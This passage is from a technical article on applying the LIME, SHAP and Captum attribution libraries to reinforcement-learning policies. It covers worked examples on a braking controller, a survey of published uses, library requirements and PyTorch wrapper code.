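# Applying LIME, SHAP and Captum to Decision Policies: Assumptions, Adaptations and Evidence

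## Classifiers, decision policies and feature attribution

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. LIME, SHAP and Captum are free software libraries that compute these scores. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Captum is Meta's collection of attribution methods for neural networks written in PyTorch, a common programming toolkit. All three were developed for models that make one prediction at a time, such as whether an applicant will default or whether a photograph contains a dog. Since about 2019, researchers have also applied them to policies, which are models that act repeatedly in an environment and whose actions affect the inputs they receive next. Most of these policies are trained by reinforcement learning,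 which uses trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

### A braking car

An engineer could train either a classifier or a policy for a car with a camera and a radar that is following another car. The classifier takes the current sensor readings and returns a label, "obstacle ahead" or "no obstacle", usually with a probability. People label thousands of past readings by hand, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier until its labels agree with theirs. The policy takes the same readings and returns an action, "brake" or "don't brake". It is trained without labels. Instead, it drives, usually in a simulator, and collects a score, and the training procedure shifts it toward behavior that scored well.

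A classifier and a policy network could have identical inputs and architecture. A library that needs only a function from numbers to numbers will run on either one, which largely explains why researchers could apply attribution tools to policies so easily.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is in a state $s_t$ at each step $t$. The state is described by features, which for the car might be its speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the gap between them. Often the agent receives only part of the state, which is called an observation. The agent takes an action $a_t$, here braking or coasting. The environment then returns a reward $r_{t+1}$, a single number, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action, $\pi(s)=a$, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, $\pi(a|s)$.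 A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run of this loop.

The goal of training is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards from a given step on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Stanford's *RL Basics* course notes give the rule of thumb that such a sum reaches about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, or around 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

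Value functions estimate future return. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

Suppose the car loses 1 point for every step of braking and 100 points for a collision, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the gap is closing. If the car brakes now, three steps of braking are enough, so the Q-value of braking is $-1 - 0.99 - 0.98 \approx -2.97$. If it coasts for one step, it will need four steps of braking afterwards, and one time in ten it will still hit the car in front on the step after that. The Q-value of coasting is therefore about $-13.4$. A deterministic policy that brakes here has $V^\pi(s) \approx -2.97$, because its state value is the Q-value of the action it picks. Even in this single state, an attribution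 could target the probability of braking, the state value, or the Q-value of any one action.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a bank's classifier gives an applicant a 70% probability of default, and its average output is 20%. A SHAP-style attribution splits the 50-point gap among the features, perhaps $+30$ for missed payments, $+25$ for existing debt and $-5$ for a long spell in the same job. It explains only why the output for this applicant differs from the model's average output, which is the baseline when no feature is known. LIME's scores instead describe how the output responds to changes near this particular input. For an image classifier, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores form a heat map over the photograph, called a saliency map. If the hot region of a "dog" photograph covers the lawn, the developer has reason to suspect that the model learned a shortcut.

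The same arithmetic applies to a policy that drives a car. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering trained a policy in 2021 to drive a simulated vehicle along a single-lane route with changing speed limits. Its state has seven features: current speed, acceleration at the previous step, the current speed limit, the next two limits, and the distances to them. The action is one number between $-1$ (full braking) and $+1$ (full acceleration).

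At 270 metres along a test route, shortly after the speed limit rose to 33.3 metres per second, the car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second and the policy output full acceleration. SHAP starts from a base rate of 0.08, the output with all features unknown. The car's speed contributes $-0.78$, its previous acceleration $+0.09$ and the current speed limit $+1.45$. The other four features contribute about 0.16, bringing the total to 1.0. Liessner and his co-authors conclude that the agent is accelerating fully mainly because the limit is high.

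That reading is sensible, but it is irrelevant to whether full acceleration was a good choice at that point. That depends on how much energy the acceleration uses and how much it reduces comfort over the following stretch of road.

### Four differences between a classifier and a policy

A classifier's predictions can be checked against known outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether a photograph contains a dog, so a developer can collect the mistakes and examine the attributions for those cases. A policy outputs actions, and a single step of braking has no correct answer to check it against. The agent receives a reward only for the action it took, and often several actions would have served equally well, such as braking gently now or more firmly a second later. An attribution can still provide evidence about why the car braked, but the developer needs other means to determine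 which decisions were errors and therefore deserve an explanation.

A policy's actions also change its next inputs. When the car brakes, it changes its own speed and the gap in front of it, and both are inputs at the next step. By contrast, when a bank's model rejects one applicant, the next applicant's file doesn't change. (Lending decisions do affect who applies over the years, but the bank's data scientists rarely consider this when explaining a single refusal.) In Liessner's car, one of the seven features is the acceleration that the agent's last action produced. When the vehicle had been accelerating, the SHAP values for that feature pushed toward more acceleration, which Liessner et al. attribute to a penalty for jerk in the reward. Part of the credit for the present action therefore goes to an earlier output of the same policy, and the explanation doesn't show what caused that earlier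 output.

Topin and Veloso (2019) also objected early, in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, that techniques borrowed from neural-network prediction explain one state at a time and leave out the actions the agent will take next. They wrote that a human supervisor cannot decide on that basis whether to trust the system.

The car's states are also correlated in time. Loan files arrive in no particular order, and one reveals little about the next. The car's state is nearly the same as it was a tenth of a second ago, so ten thousand consecutive steps contain far fewer distinct situations than ten thousand loan files. The policy's behavior also correlates the features with one another. For example, a car that keeps its distance rarely combines a high speed with a small gap. Attribution methods alter or hide some features and measure how the output changes, and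 carelessly mixing values produces situations that never occurred in training. For this reason, Liessner and colleagues rejected random inputs when choosing which states to explain. They let the agent drive new routes and recorded the states it passed through.

Finally, a policy's success is judged over a whole run. A classifier's accuracy is an average over separate predictions, so explaining each prediction covers most of what its users care about. Liessner's car has to finish a route in a given time using as little energy as possible, and at every step the reward combines penalties for driving below the limit, using energy, jerking and speeding. In the traffic-signal case of *SPOTting the Future* (2026), the objective is the total time that vehicles spend waiting at a junction. A policy can fail at such a task through many unremarkable choices, or succeed because of one odd choice that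 helps only many steps later. Averaging the attributions over a run gives each feature's average influence on the policy's actions, but doesn't explain why the run succeeded or failed.

### How the tools reached controllers

Traffic-signal control was among the earliest applications of feature attribution to decision policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) trained an agent on real traffic data from a roundabout whose signals have 11 phases, each a combination of green and red lights. They used SHAP to estimate how road-detector readings affected the agent's choice of phase, and concluded that a complex policy can be meaningfully explained in terms of traffic volume and lane occupancy. Liessner and colleagues cite this work as a precedent but say it left the problems of overfitting and unintuitive explanations open.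 By July 2020, *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* had reported that most attempts to make traffic-light controllers interpretable used SHAP, though it cited only two papers in support.

Researchers soon applied SHAP to other controllers. *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) applies it to an agent that learns Q-values and reports each feature's effect on each available action. *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to power-grid control. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the closest match to the braking car, an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which one car follows another. The following car's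 state contains the distance between them and both speeds, and its actions are Slower, Idle and Faster. SHAP scores each feature's influence on the choice of action.

These papers all follow nearly the same procedure. They train an agent, record states from test runs, pass the network and the states to SHAP, and plot the result. They often keep SHAP's vocabulary as well. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), for example, applies the SHAP package to an agent that steers a simulated bicycle, and refers to the steering angle the agent sets as its "prediction". In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) criticise this line of work for never examining what the resulting scores mean for an agent.

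The best count of works that apply these tools to decision policies comes from *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It lists 13 works that use SHAP to explain single actions and six that use it to explain a policy as a whole. Four appear on both lists, which leaves 15 distinct works. Three works use LIME, including one on Pensieve, an agent that picks the quality of streamed video, and one on a heating and ventilation controller. Captum does not appear under its own name in these lists, but Saulières counts seven works that draw saliency maps using gradients, the kind of technique Captum packages.

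Those 15 works are about 6% of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field. This figure understates the use of SHAP, however. Saulières's SHAP lists include neither the bicycle experiment nor Cui's car-following experiment, and a survey of explanation methods can easily miss applied papers in which engineers run the package on a finished controller as one step. Saliency maps appear in more works, 32, but they suit agents that see images. Where the state is a list of named quantities such as speed or pressure, SHAP is the usual choice among tools that score the features of an existing policy. It was still in use in 2025, when *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* applied it to a learned controller for industrial compressed air. Uptake is uneven, though. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*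 (2024) found that explanations of any kind were still rare for learned controllers in the energy sector, and attributed this to a lack of readily available methods.

Of the works the survey classifies, 176 explain a policy as a whole, 90 explain a single action, and only 13 explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that so few explain sequences because of the influence of research on classifiers, where the only options are to explain one decision or the entire model. This is plausible, since a classifier has no sequences to explain.

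Anyone who applies these tools to a policy therefore has to decide which output to explain, what it means for the agent not to know a feature, how to treat consequences that arrive many steps later, and how to check that the scores match what changes the agent's behaviour. Experiments with people are needed to show whether the scores help anyone, from a lay observer to the engineer who must repair the controller, but only 55 of the 238 papers Saulières reviewed included a user study.

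## What LIME, SHAP and Captum compute and what they require of a model

The main methods in LIME, SHAP and Captum all evaluate a model on inputs other than the one it actually received. They differ in which inputs they try and in how they turn the outputs into scores. A controller with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let $a$ be 1 if there is an obstacle ahead and 0 if not, let $b$ be 1 if the road is wet and 0 if it is dry, and let the brake force, on a scale from 0 to 1, be

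$$f(a,b) = 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.2ab$$

This car always brakes with a force of at least 0.2. An obstacle adds 0.6, and a wet road adds another 0.2, but only when there is also an obstacle. The brake force in the state $(1,1)$, an obstacle on a wet road, is therefore 1.0, which is 0.8 more than on a clear, dry road. The obstacle alone accounts for 0.6 of that difference. The remaining 0.2 requires both conditions, and attribution methods disagree mostly about how to divide it between them.

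### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model around one input and presents the model's weights as the explanation. It first describes the input as a list of ones and zeros, where each entry shows whether something a person can recognise is present. An entry might stand for a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image, even if the classifier works with three colour values per pixel.

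LIME then makes many altered copies by switching off random subsets of the ones. It converts each copy $z'$ back into a full input $z$, for instance by greying out the missing patches, and queries the model for $f(z)$. Each copy gets a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original input $x$:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly distant copies stop counting. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises the weighted squared error

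$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

while using at most $K$ features. An exact search over all sets of $K$ features would take too long. LIME therefore picks the features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and fits their weights by least squares.

For the brake controller, suppose LIME samples all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ equally often, takes $D^2$ to be the number of features switched off, and uses $\sigma = 1$. The state $(1,1)$ then has weight 1, the two states with one feature off have weight 0.37, and $(0,0)$ has weight 0.14. The best linear fit gives the obstacle a score of 0.746 and the wet road 0.146. It predicts a brake force of 0.986 at $(1,1)$, slightly below the true 1.0. Changing the kernel width $\sigma$ changes the scores even though the controller stays the same. A narrower kernel moves them toward 0.8 and 0.2, and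 a very wide one moves them toward 0.7 and 0.1.

Ribeiro and his co-authors name two limits of LIME. The readable features may be unable to express what the model does. For example, the presence or absence of image patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model may also be too nonlinear near the input for any linear model to fit it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user, and the library computes an $R^2$ score for this.

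Most controllers' states are tables of numbers, which LIME handles differently from text and images. According to its documentation, LIME by default divides each numerical feature into quartiles of the training data and treats the quartiles as categories. It draws replacement categories as often as they occur in that data, and counts a feature as "on" when the copy falls in the same quartile as the original. A score for speed therefore applies to being in that speed range. The explanation won't show that a policy brakes at 21 metres per second but not at 20 if both speeds fall in the same quartile.

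### SHAP

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to share a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Winning a vote requires a majority, and any two parties together form one, so each party's Shapley value is one third despite the difference in seats.

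In SHAP, the players are features and the payout is the model's output. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let the characteristic function $v(C)$ be the output when the model knows only the features in the subset $C$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to those in $C$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. The whole expression is therefore the average contribution of $i$ over all orderings.

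The brake controller has two such orders. If an unknown feature takes the value 0, revealing the obstacle first raises the force from 0.2 to 0.8, and revealing the wet road then adds 0.2. Revealing the wet road first doesn't change the force, and revealing the obstacle then adds 0.8. The obstacle's average contribution is 0.7, and the wet road's is 0.1.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between the output with all features known and with none. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Symmetry requires two features that make the same difference to every subset to get the same score, and nullity requires a feature that never makes a difference to get zero. Beechey and colleagues add that nullity follows from the other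 three axioms, but this appears to be a mistake, because splitting the total equally among all features satisfies those three and still gives credit to a feature the model ignores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same formula from three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises. They also use the result to criticize LIME, whose designers chose its kernel and penalty heuristically. With those choices, the scores can fail to add up to the output, as with the brake controller above.

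None of these axioms determines $v$. A trained network needs a value for every input, so "the output when the gap is unknown" is undefined without a rule for filling in the gap's value. Lundberg and Lee define $v(C)$ as the expected output given the known features, then assume the features are independent to make it easier to compute. For policies, it matters whether the rule ignores the known features or takes them into account when filling in the rest, as a later section discusses.

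The exact formula requires $v$ for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for arbitrary models, estimates the scores by regression:

1. It samples subsets of features, called coalitions, and writes each as a list of ones (known) and zeros (hidden).
2. It keeps the actual values of the known features and fills in the hidden ones from the background data.
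3. It queries the model on the completed inputs and averages the outputs for each coalition.
4. It fits a linear model to these averages, and the coefficients are the SHAP values.

The regression gives a coalition with $k$ of the $M$ features the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

For the seven features of Liessner's car, a coalition with one or six known features has weight 1/7, and one with three or four has weight 1/70. Small and large coalitions count most because they show what one feature does alone or what its removal does to an almost complete input. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the average output when no features are known and the actual output when all are. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights over all coalitions returns the Shapley values exactly.

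*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as a linear approximation fitted to on/off changes around one input, which also fairly describes LIME. It represents a hidden feature as its value multiplied by zero. The SHAP library is more general, and sets hidden features to zero only if the background data consists of zeros.

For a policy, the obvious source of background data is the observations recorded while the agent runs. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested how much of this data KernelSHAP needs. They trained agents on six simulated control tasks, mostly robots learning to walk or swim, and recorded 10 episodes of each agent, which gave about 1,700 observations for a moon lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to between 1 and 100 background rows, either by random sampling or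 by using cluster centres, and compared the resulting SHAP values with those from 1,000 rows.

With random sampling, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. Clustering usually gave smaller errors and took seconds, while computing the SHAP values took hours. Five rows were enough to bring the error below the natural spread of the scores. Using so few rows saves computation, but these results concern only sampling error. All the rows came from the same agent's successful behaviour, so the experiment does not test whether that behaviour is the right comparison for a given question.

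KernelSHAP is only one of the methods in the SHAP library. The library's *API Reference* lists others for tree ensembles, linear models and neural networks, including one based on an extension of integrated gradients. A paper that reports "SHAP values" for a neural policy may have used any of several approximations, so readers need the name of the explainer to know which one.

### Integrated gradients and the rest of Captum

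*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) sorts most of the Captum library's methods into two groups. The first group uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and the second alters the input and compares outputs. The library can also attribute an output to neurons inside the network, or a neuron's activity to the inputs.

A plain gradient is quick to compute but easy to misread. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. This problem is common in controllers because their actuators have limits. If the brake command has already reached its maximum, a slightly closer obstacle doesn't change it, so the plain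 gradient for the obstacle's distance is zero when the car is braking hardest.

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by starting elsewhere. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, and the method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$, adding up the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

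Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled. For the brake controller, with baseline $(0,0)$, the path consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The gradient for the obstacle is $0.6 + 0.2b$, which equals $0.6 + 0.2\alpha$ along the path and averages 0.7. The gradient for the wet road is $0.2a$, which equals $0.2\alpha$ along the path and averages 0.1.

The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, is the counterpart of SHAP's efficiency axiom and holds for any network whose output is continuous and has gradients almost everywhere. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and the gap between the summed scores and the true difference measures the approximation error. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

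Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values for this controller because both methods split a product of features equally, and $f$ contains only products in which no feature appears twice. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the methods can differ, using the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which could describe a car that obeys the lower of two speed limits. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley calculation gives each feature one half, since the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

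Integrated Gradients was introduced with an attempt to justify its straight path by axioms, since its closest rivals also integrate gradients but along other paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies new sets of axioms that only this method satisfies. But an engineer with two conflicting heat maps still has to decide which set of axioms fits the question.

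Occlusion is a simpler method that replaces part of the input, usually a rectangle of an image, with baseline values and records how much the output changes. In the brake example, occluding one feature at a time gives 0.8 for the obstacle and 0.2 for the wet road. Removing either feature also removes their joint effect of 0.2, so occlusion counts that effect twice.

### What the brake example assumes

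The results for the state $(1,1)$ are:

| Method | Reference | Obstacle | Wet road | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0,0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| LIME, $\sigma = 1$ | features switched to 0 | 0.746 | 0.146 | 0.892 |
| Shapley values | (0,0) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | (0,0) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients | (1,0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

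The last row changes only the reference, from a clear, dry road to a dry road with an obstacle, and this matters more than the choice of method. The obstacle now scores zero, although the car would hardly brake without it. The zero is correct because the scores now explain why the car brakes harder here than it would on a dry road with the same obstacle.

Background data with several reference states mixes such questions. Suppose the background is a recording with equal numbers of steps at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. By linearity, the SHAP values are the averages of the values computed against each reference, 0.35 for the obstacle and 0.15 for the wet road. If the car had met more obstacles during the recording, the obstacle's score would be lower, even with the same controller in the same state. The user has to choose a reference that suits the question, and for a policy the choice is rarely as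 obvious as a black image is for a photograph.

The example also assumes that the state is a fixed list of features with a stable meaning. In traffic, the number of nearby cars varies. If a policy receives them sorted by distance, the feature "speed of the second car" refers to a different vehicle after an overtaking manoeuvre, and averaging its scores over the run mixes the two vehicles. Pixels have fixed positions, but a single pixel means little on its own, so LIME groups them into patches.

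The formulas above all divide a single number, such as brake force, among the inputs. The four-legged robot in Engelhardt's experiments has 27 observations and sets 8 joint torques at each step, so a complete explanation of one step consists of 216 scores, which someone must select from or combine.

Finally, the methods vary the features separately. The Shapley calculation uses the brake force at $(0,1)$, a wet road without an obstacle, which is a possible state. If $b$ instead meant "the obstacle is less than ten metres away", $(0,1)$ would describe a nearby obstacle that doesn't exist. The formula for $f$ would still return 0.2, and a neural network would also return some number, despite having had no training on such a state. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations distort Shapley-style scores.

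Integrated gradients has a similar problem because its path runs through $(0.5, 0.5)$, which represents half an obstacle on a half-wet road. Suppose an engineer replaces the term $0.2ab$ with $0.2a^2b$. Squaring 0 or 1 has no effect, so the car brakes exactly as before in all four real situations, and the Shapley values stay at 0.7 and 0.1. But integrated gradients now gives about 0.73 and 0.07, so two controllers with identical behavior on the road get different explanations.

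### What each library expects

For each library, the table gives the requirements of the tool an engineer would most likely use on a list of state features. The requirements come from LIME's documentation, the KernelSHAP page of SHAP's documentation, and Captum's *Integrated Gradients*.

| | LIME: LimeTabularExplainer | SHAP: KernelExplainer | Captum: IntegratedGradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | returns class probabilities, or predictions in regression mode | returns one or more numbers per row | PyTorch function with usable gradients |
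| Input | one row to explain; the function must accept many rows | matrix of samples × features | tensor with examples along the first dimension |
| Output explained | `labels`, by default index 1 | every output | `target` index, unnecessary if there is one number per example |
| Reference | training data | background data | baseline, by default zero |
| Result | list of features and weights | samples × features, with a third dimension if there are several outputs | same shape as the input |
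| Default effort | 5,000 samples, up to 10 features | 2 × features + 2,048 evaluations, up to 10 features | 50 steps |

Captum needs a target index because, according to its *FAQ*, each method measures how important the inputs are to a single output value. SHAP instead repeats the calculation for each output. LIME's documentation also describes an explainer for recurrent networks, whose input covers several time steps. This explainer flattens the history into one row, so last second's speed and this second's speed become separate features.

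Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, KernelExplainer has kept only ten features by default. For the four-legged robot, at least 17 of the 27 observations would therefore get a score of exactly zero, whether or not the policy uses them. Some simplification is reasonable, because the default sampling budget for that robot is 2,102 evaluations and there are about 134 million possible coalitions. But a reader of the resulting chart could easily assume that observations outside the top ten are irrelevant.

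SHAP version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, changed the result for models with several outputs from a list to a single array. In code written before that change, `scores[1]` selected the scores for the second action. The same expression now selects the scores for the second state, so old code may still run and produce a plausible but wrong chart.

SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026. That version began logging a message when SHAP uses only a sample of the background data. A release candidate for 0.53.0 followed. Anaconda's *captum* page lists Captum 0.9.0.

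The standard examples for SHAP and Captum offer little guidance on policies. SHAP's bundled datasets include census records, house prices, film reviews, irises and photographs, and none contains an agent's decisions. Captum's attribution tutorials cover text and image models, house prices, recommendation systems and the language model Llama 2. The closest match is a toy classifier in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* guide, which outputs ten class probabilities. A policy with ten actions would have the same form, so an engineer could copy the code almost unchanged.

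### Wrapping a policy

The code below connects a discrete policy, such as one that chooses between Slower, Idle and Faster, to all three libraries. It assumes a PyTorch network that returns one raw score per action.

```python
def probs(x):                          # x: states × features
    x = torch.as_tensor(x, dtype=torch.float32)
    return torch.softmax(policy(x), dim=1)

def probs_np(x):                       # LIME and SHAP use NumPy arrays
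    return probs(x).detach().numpy()

LimeTabularExplainer(recorded).explain_instance(state, probs_np)
shap.KernelExplainer(probs_np, background).shap_values(states)
IntegratedGradients(probs).attribute(states_tensor, target=0)
```

The three calls explain different outputs. The LIME call explains output 1, which is Idle if the actions are in the order above, even when the policy chose Slower. SHAP explains all three actions, and Captum explains Slower because the code sets `target=0`. The Captum call sets no baseline, so Captum uses a row of zeros. For a car following another, zeros mean standing still with no gap to the vehicle in front, which is closer to a collision than to a neutral starting point.

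The wrapper returns probabilities. It could return the raw scores instead, but this would change the attributions. The next section compares such options. Returning the number of the chosen action would be a mistake. SHAP would accept it and average over the background rows, so an even mix of Slower (0) and Faster (2) would come out as Idle (1). Captum can't compute useful gradients for an action number. Its FAQ covers the equivalent case of a model that outputs the index of a word, and recommends using the word's score or probability.

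A continuous policy often returns the mean and the spread of a distribution for each part of the action:

```python
def first_action(x):
    x = torch.as_tensor(x, dtype=torch.float32)
    mean, spread = policy(x)
    return mean[:, 0]                  # keep one action dimension

def first_action_np(x):
    return first_action(x).detach().numpy()

LimeTabularExplainer(recorded, mode="regression").explain_instance(
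    state, first_action_np)
shap.KernelExplainer(first_action_np, background).shap_values(states)
IntegratedGradients(first_action).attribute(states_tensor, baselines=reference)
```

This wrapper drops the spread, so a feature that makes the agent less certain without changing its average action will score zero. It also drops every action dimension except the first. If other software limits the command before it reaches the brakes, the attribution covers the original command, so a feature may get credit for braking force that the car never applied.

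Many controllers also rescale their observations before the network receives them, typically by subtracting each feature's average from training. A baseline of zero then means an average state if the wrapper takes rescaled values, but zero metres and zero metres per second if it takes the original values and rescales them internally, a difference of one line of code.

A policy with memory receives its own internal state from the previous step along with the new observation, so the user must also decide how to treat that state. Captum lets the user pass it as an additional argument, which it holds fixed and excludes from the scores. All the attribution then goes to the current observation, even if the action depended mostly on something the agent observed ten seconds earlier.

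## Which output of a policy is being explained

An attribution divides one number among the features, and a policy provides several numbers, so the user has to choose which one to explain. Suppose the braking car from the first section is closer than usual to the vehicle in front. The small gap correctly gets a positive score for the probability of braking, because it is the reason the car brakes. It also correctly gets a negative score for the Q-value of braking, because it makes a collision more likely whatever the car does.

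| Target | In the braking car | What a feature's score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a discrete action, $\pi(a \mid s)$ | chance of choosing "brake" | how far the feature makes this action likelier than average |
| Mean of a continuous action, $\mu(s)$ | average brake force the policy commands | how far the feature moves the command from its average |
| Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ | predicted return if the car brakes now | how far the feature changes the prediction for this action |
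| State value, $V(s)$ | predicted return from this state on | how far the feature changes the prediction for this state |
| Return obtained, $G_t$ | points the car goes on to collect | how much the agent gains or loses by knowing the feature |

Action probabilities and means come from the network that controls the agent. Q-values and state values are estimates of future return. Some agents pick their actions by comparing Q-values. Others have a separate network, the critic, which learns these estimates during training and is not used to choose actions afterwards.

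Measuring how the return depends on a feature requires running the agent without that feature and adding up the rewards, because no network outputs the return. Engelhardt and colleagues note that SHAP could explain an episode's return instead of an action, but they left this for future work because it takes more computation.

### Discrete actions

The number that software assigns to a discrete action is a poor target to explain because the mean of several such numbers can stand for an action the agent never chooses. For example, the numbers for Slower and Faster average to the number for Idle. Renumbering the actions would also change the attribution scores without changing the policy. Beechey and colleagues ruled out this target in 2023 because summing discrete actions is meaningless.

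The usual remedy is to explain the probability of one action at a time. For a deterministic policy, this is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest. Averaging these values over states gives the share of states in which the agent takes that action. Each feature's scores add up to zero across the actions, so a feature that makes "brake" 0.25 more likely makes the other actions 0.25 less likely in total.

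Most policy networks first compute a raw score for each action and then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores $z$. If a feature raises every raw score by 1, its attribution is 1 when the target is a raw score and 0 when the target is a probability. An attribution of 0 is the better answer to why the agent chose this action.

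Probabilities have a different problem because they flatten out near 1. With three actions, if the raw score for "Slower" leads the other two by 5 points, its probability is already 0.987. A feature that extends the lead to 8 points raises the probability only to 0.999, so it gets almost no credit. The difference between two raw scores, $z_a - z_b$, equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' probabilities and avoids both problems, but the user has to name the alternative action $b$.

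### Continuous actions and a robot with a laser scanner

For a continuous policy, the natural output to explain is the mean of its action distribution. Averaging this mean over states gives a valid action, but not always a sensible one. For example, a car facing an obstacle might steer hard left in some states and hard right in others. The average would be straight ahead, and SHAP would use it as the baseline for every attribution score.

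Explaining an agent that controls several things at once takes a separate set of scores for each. *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) studies a small wheeled robot that drives to a randomly chosen goal in a simulated room. The agent has 182 inputs, made up of 180 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR) plus the distance and direction of the goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, so explaining one step takes 364 scores.

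Remman and Lekkas explained the mean of each action and coloured the laser points on a map by their scores. In one case, the goal lay beyond the gap between two columns, and readings from each column pushed the turning speed toward the opposite side. In another, the goal was behind the robot, and readings from a column straight ahead lowered the forward speed. A human driver would react to the columns in the same way.

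The scores for the walls were harder to interpret. They looked noisy, and in the first step of every run many were large with no visible pattern. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the policy memorised the room, because if it simply avoided obstacles, they would expect the nearest ones to get the largest scores. This is plausible, since the robot trained only in that room. But neighbouring laser readings are nearly identical, so an approximate method could also produce this noise by dividing credit among them more or less arbitrarily. Driving the robot in a different room would test for memorisation more directly.

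The scores sometimes changed drastically from one step to the next. To make the maps readable, Remman and Lekkas grouped nearby laser points and showed each group's average, though they conceded that this could hide some of the policy's complexity. They used Deep SHAP, the SHAP library's faster method for neural networks, which produced 14.5 explanations per second. KernelSHAP produced only 0.44, too few for someone watching the robot live.

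Engelhardt and his co-authors found similar differences between action dimensions in a simulated swimming robot with two rotors. The velocity of the robot's tip along one axis had the largest influence on one rotor and hardly any on the other. To rank features for the whole robot, they combine the dimensions:

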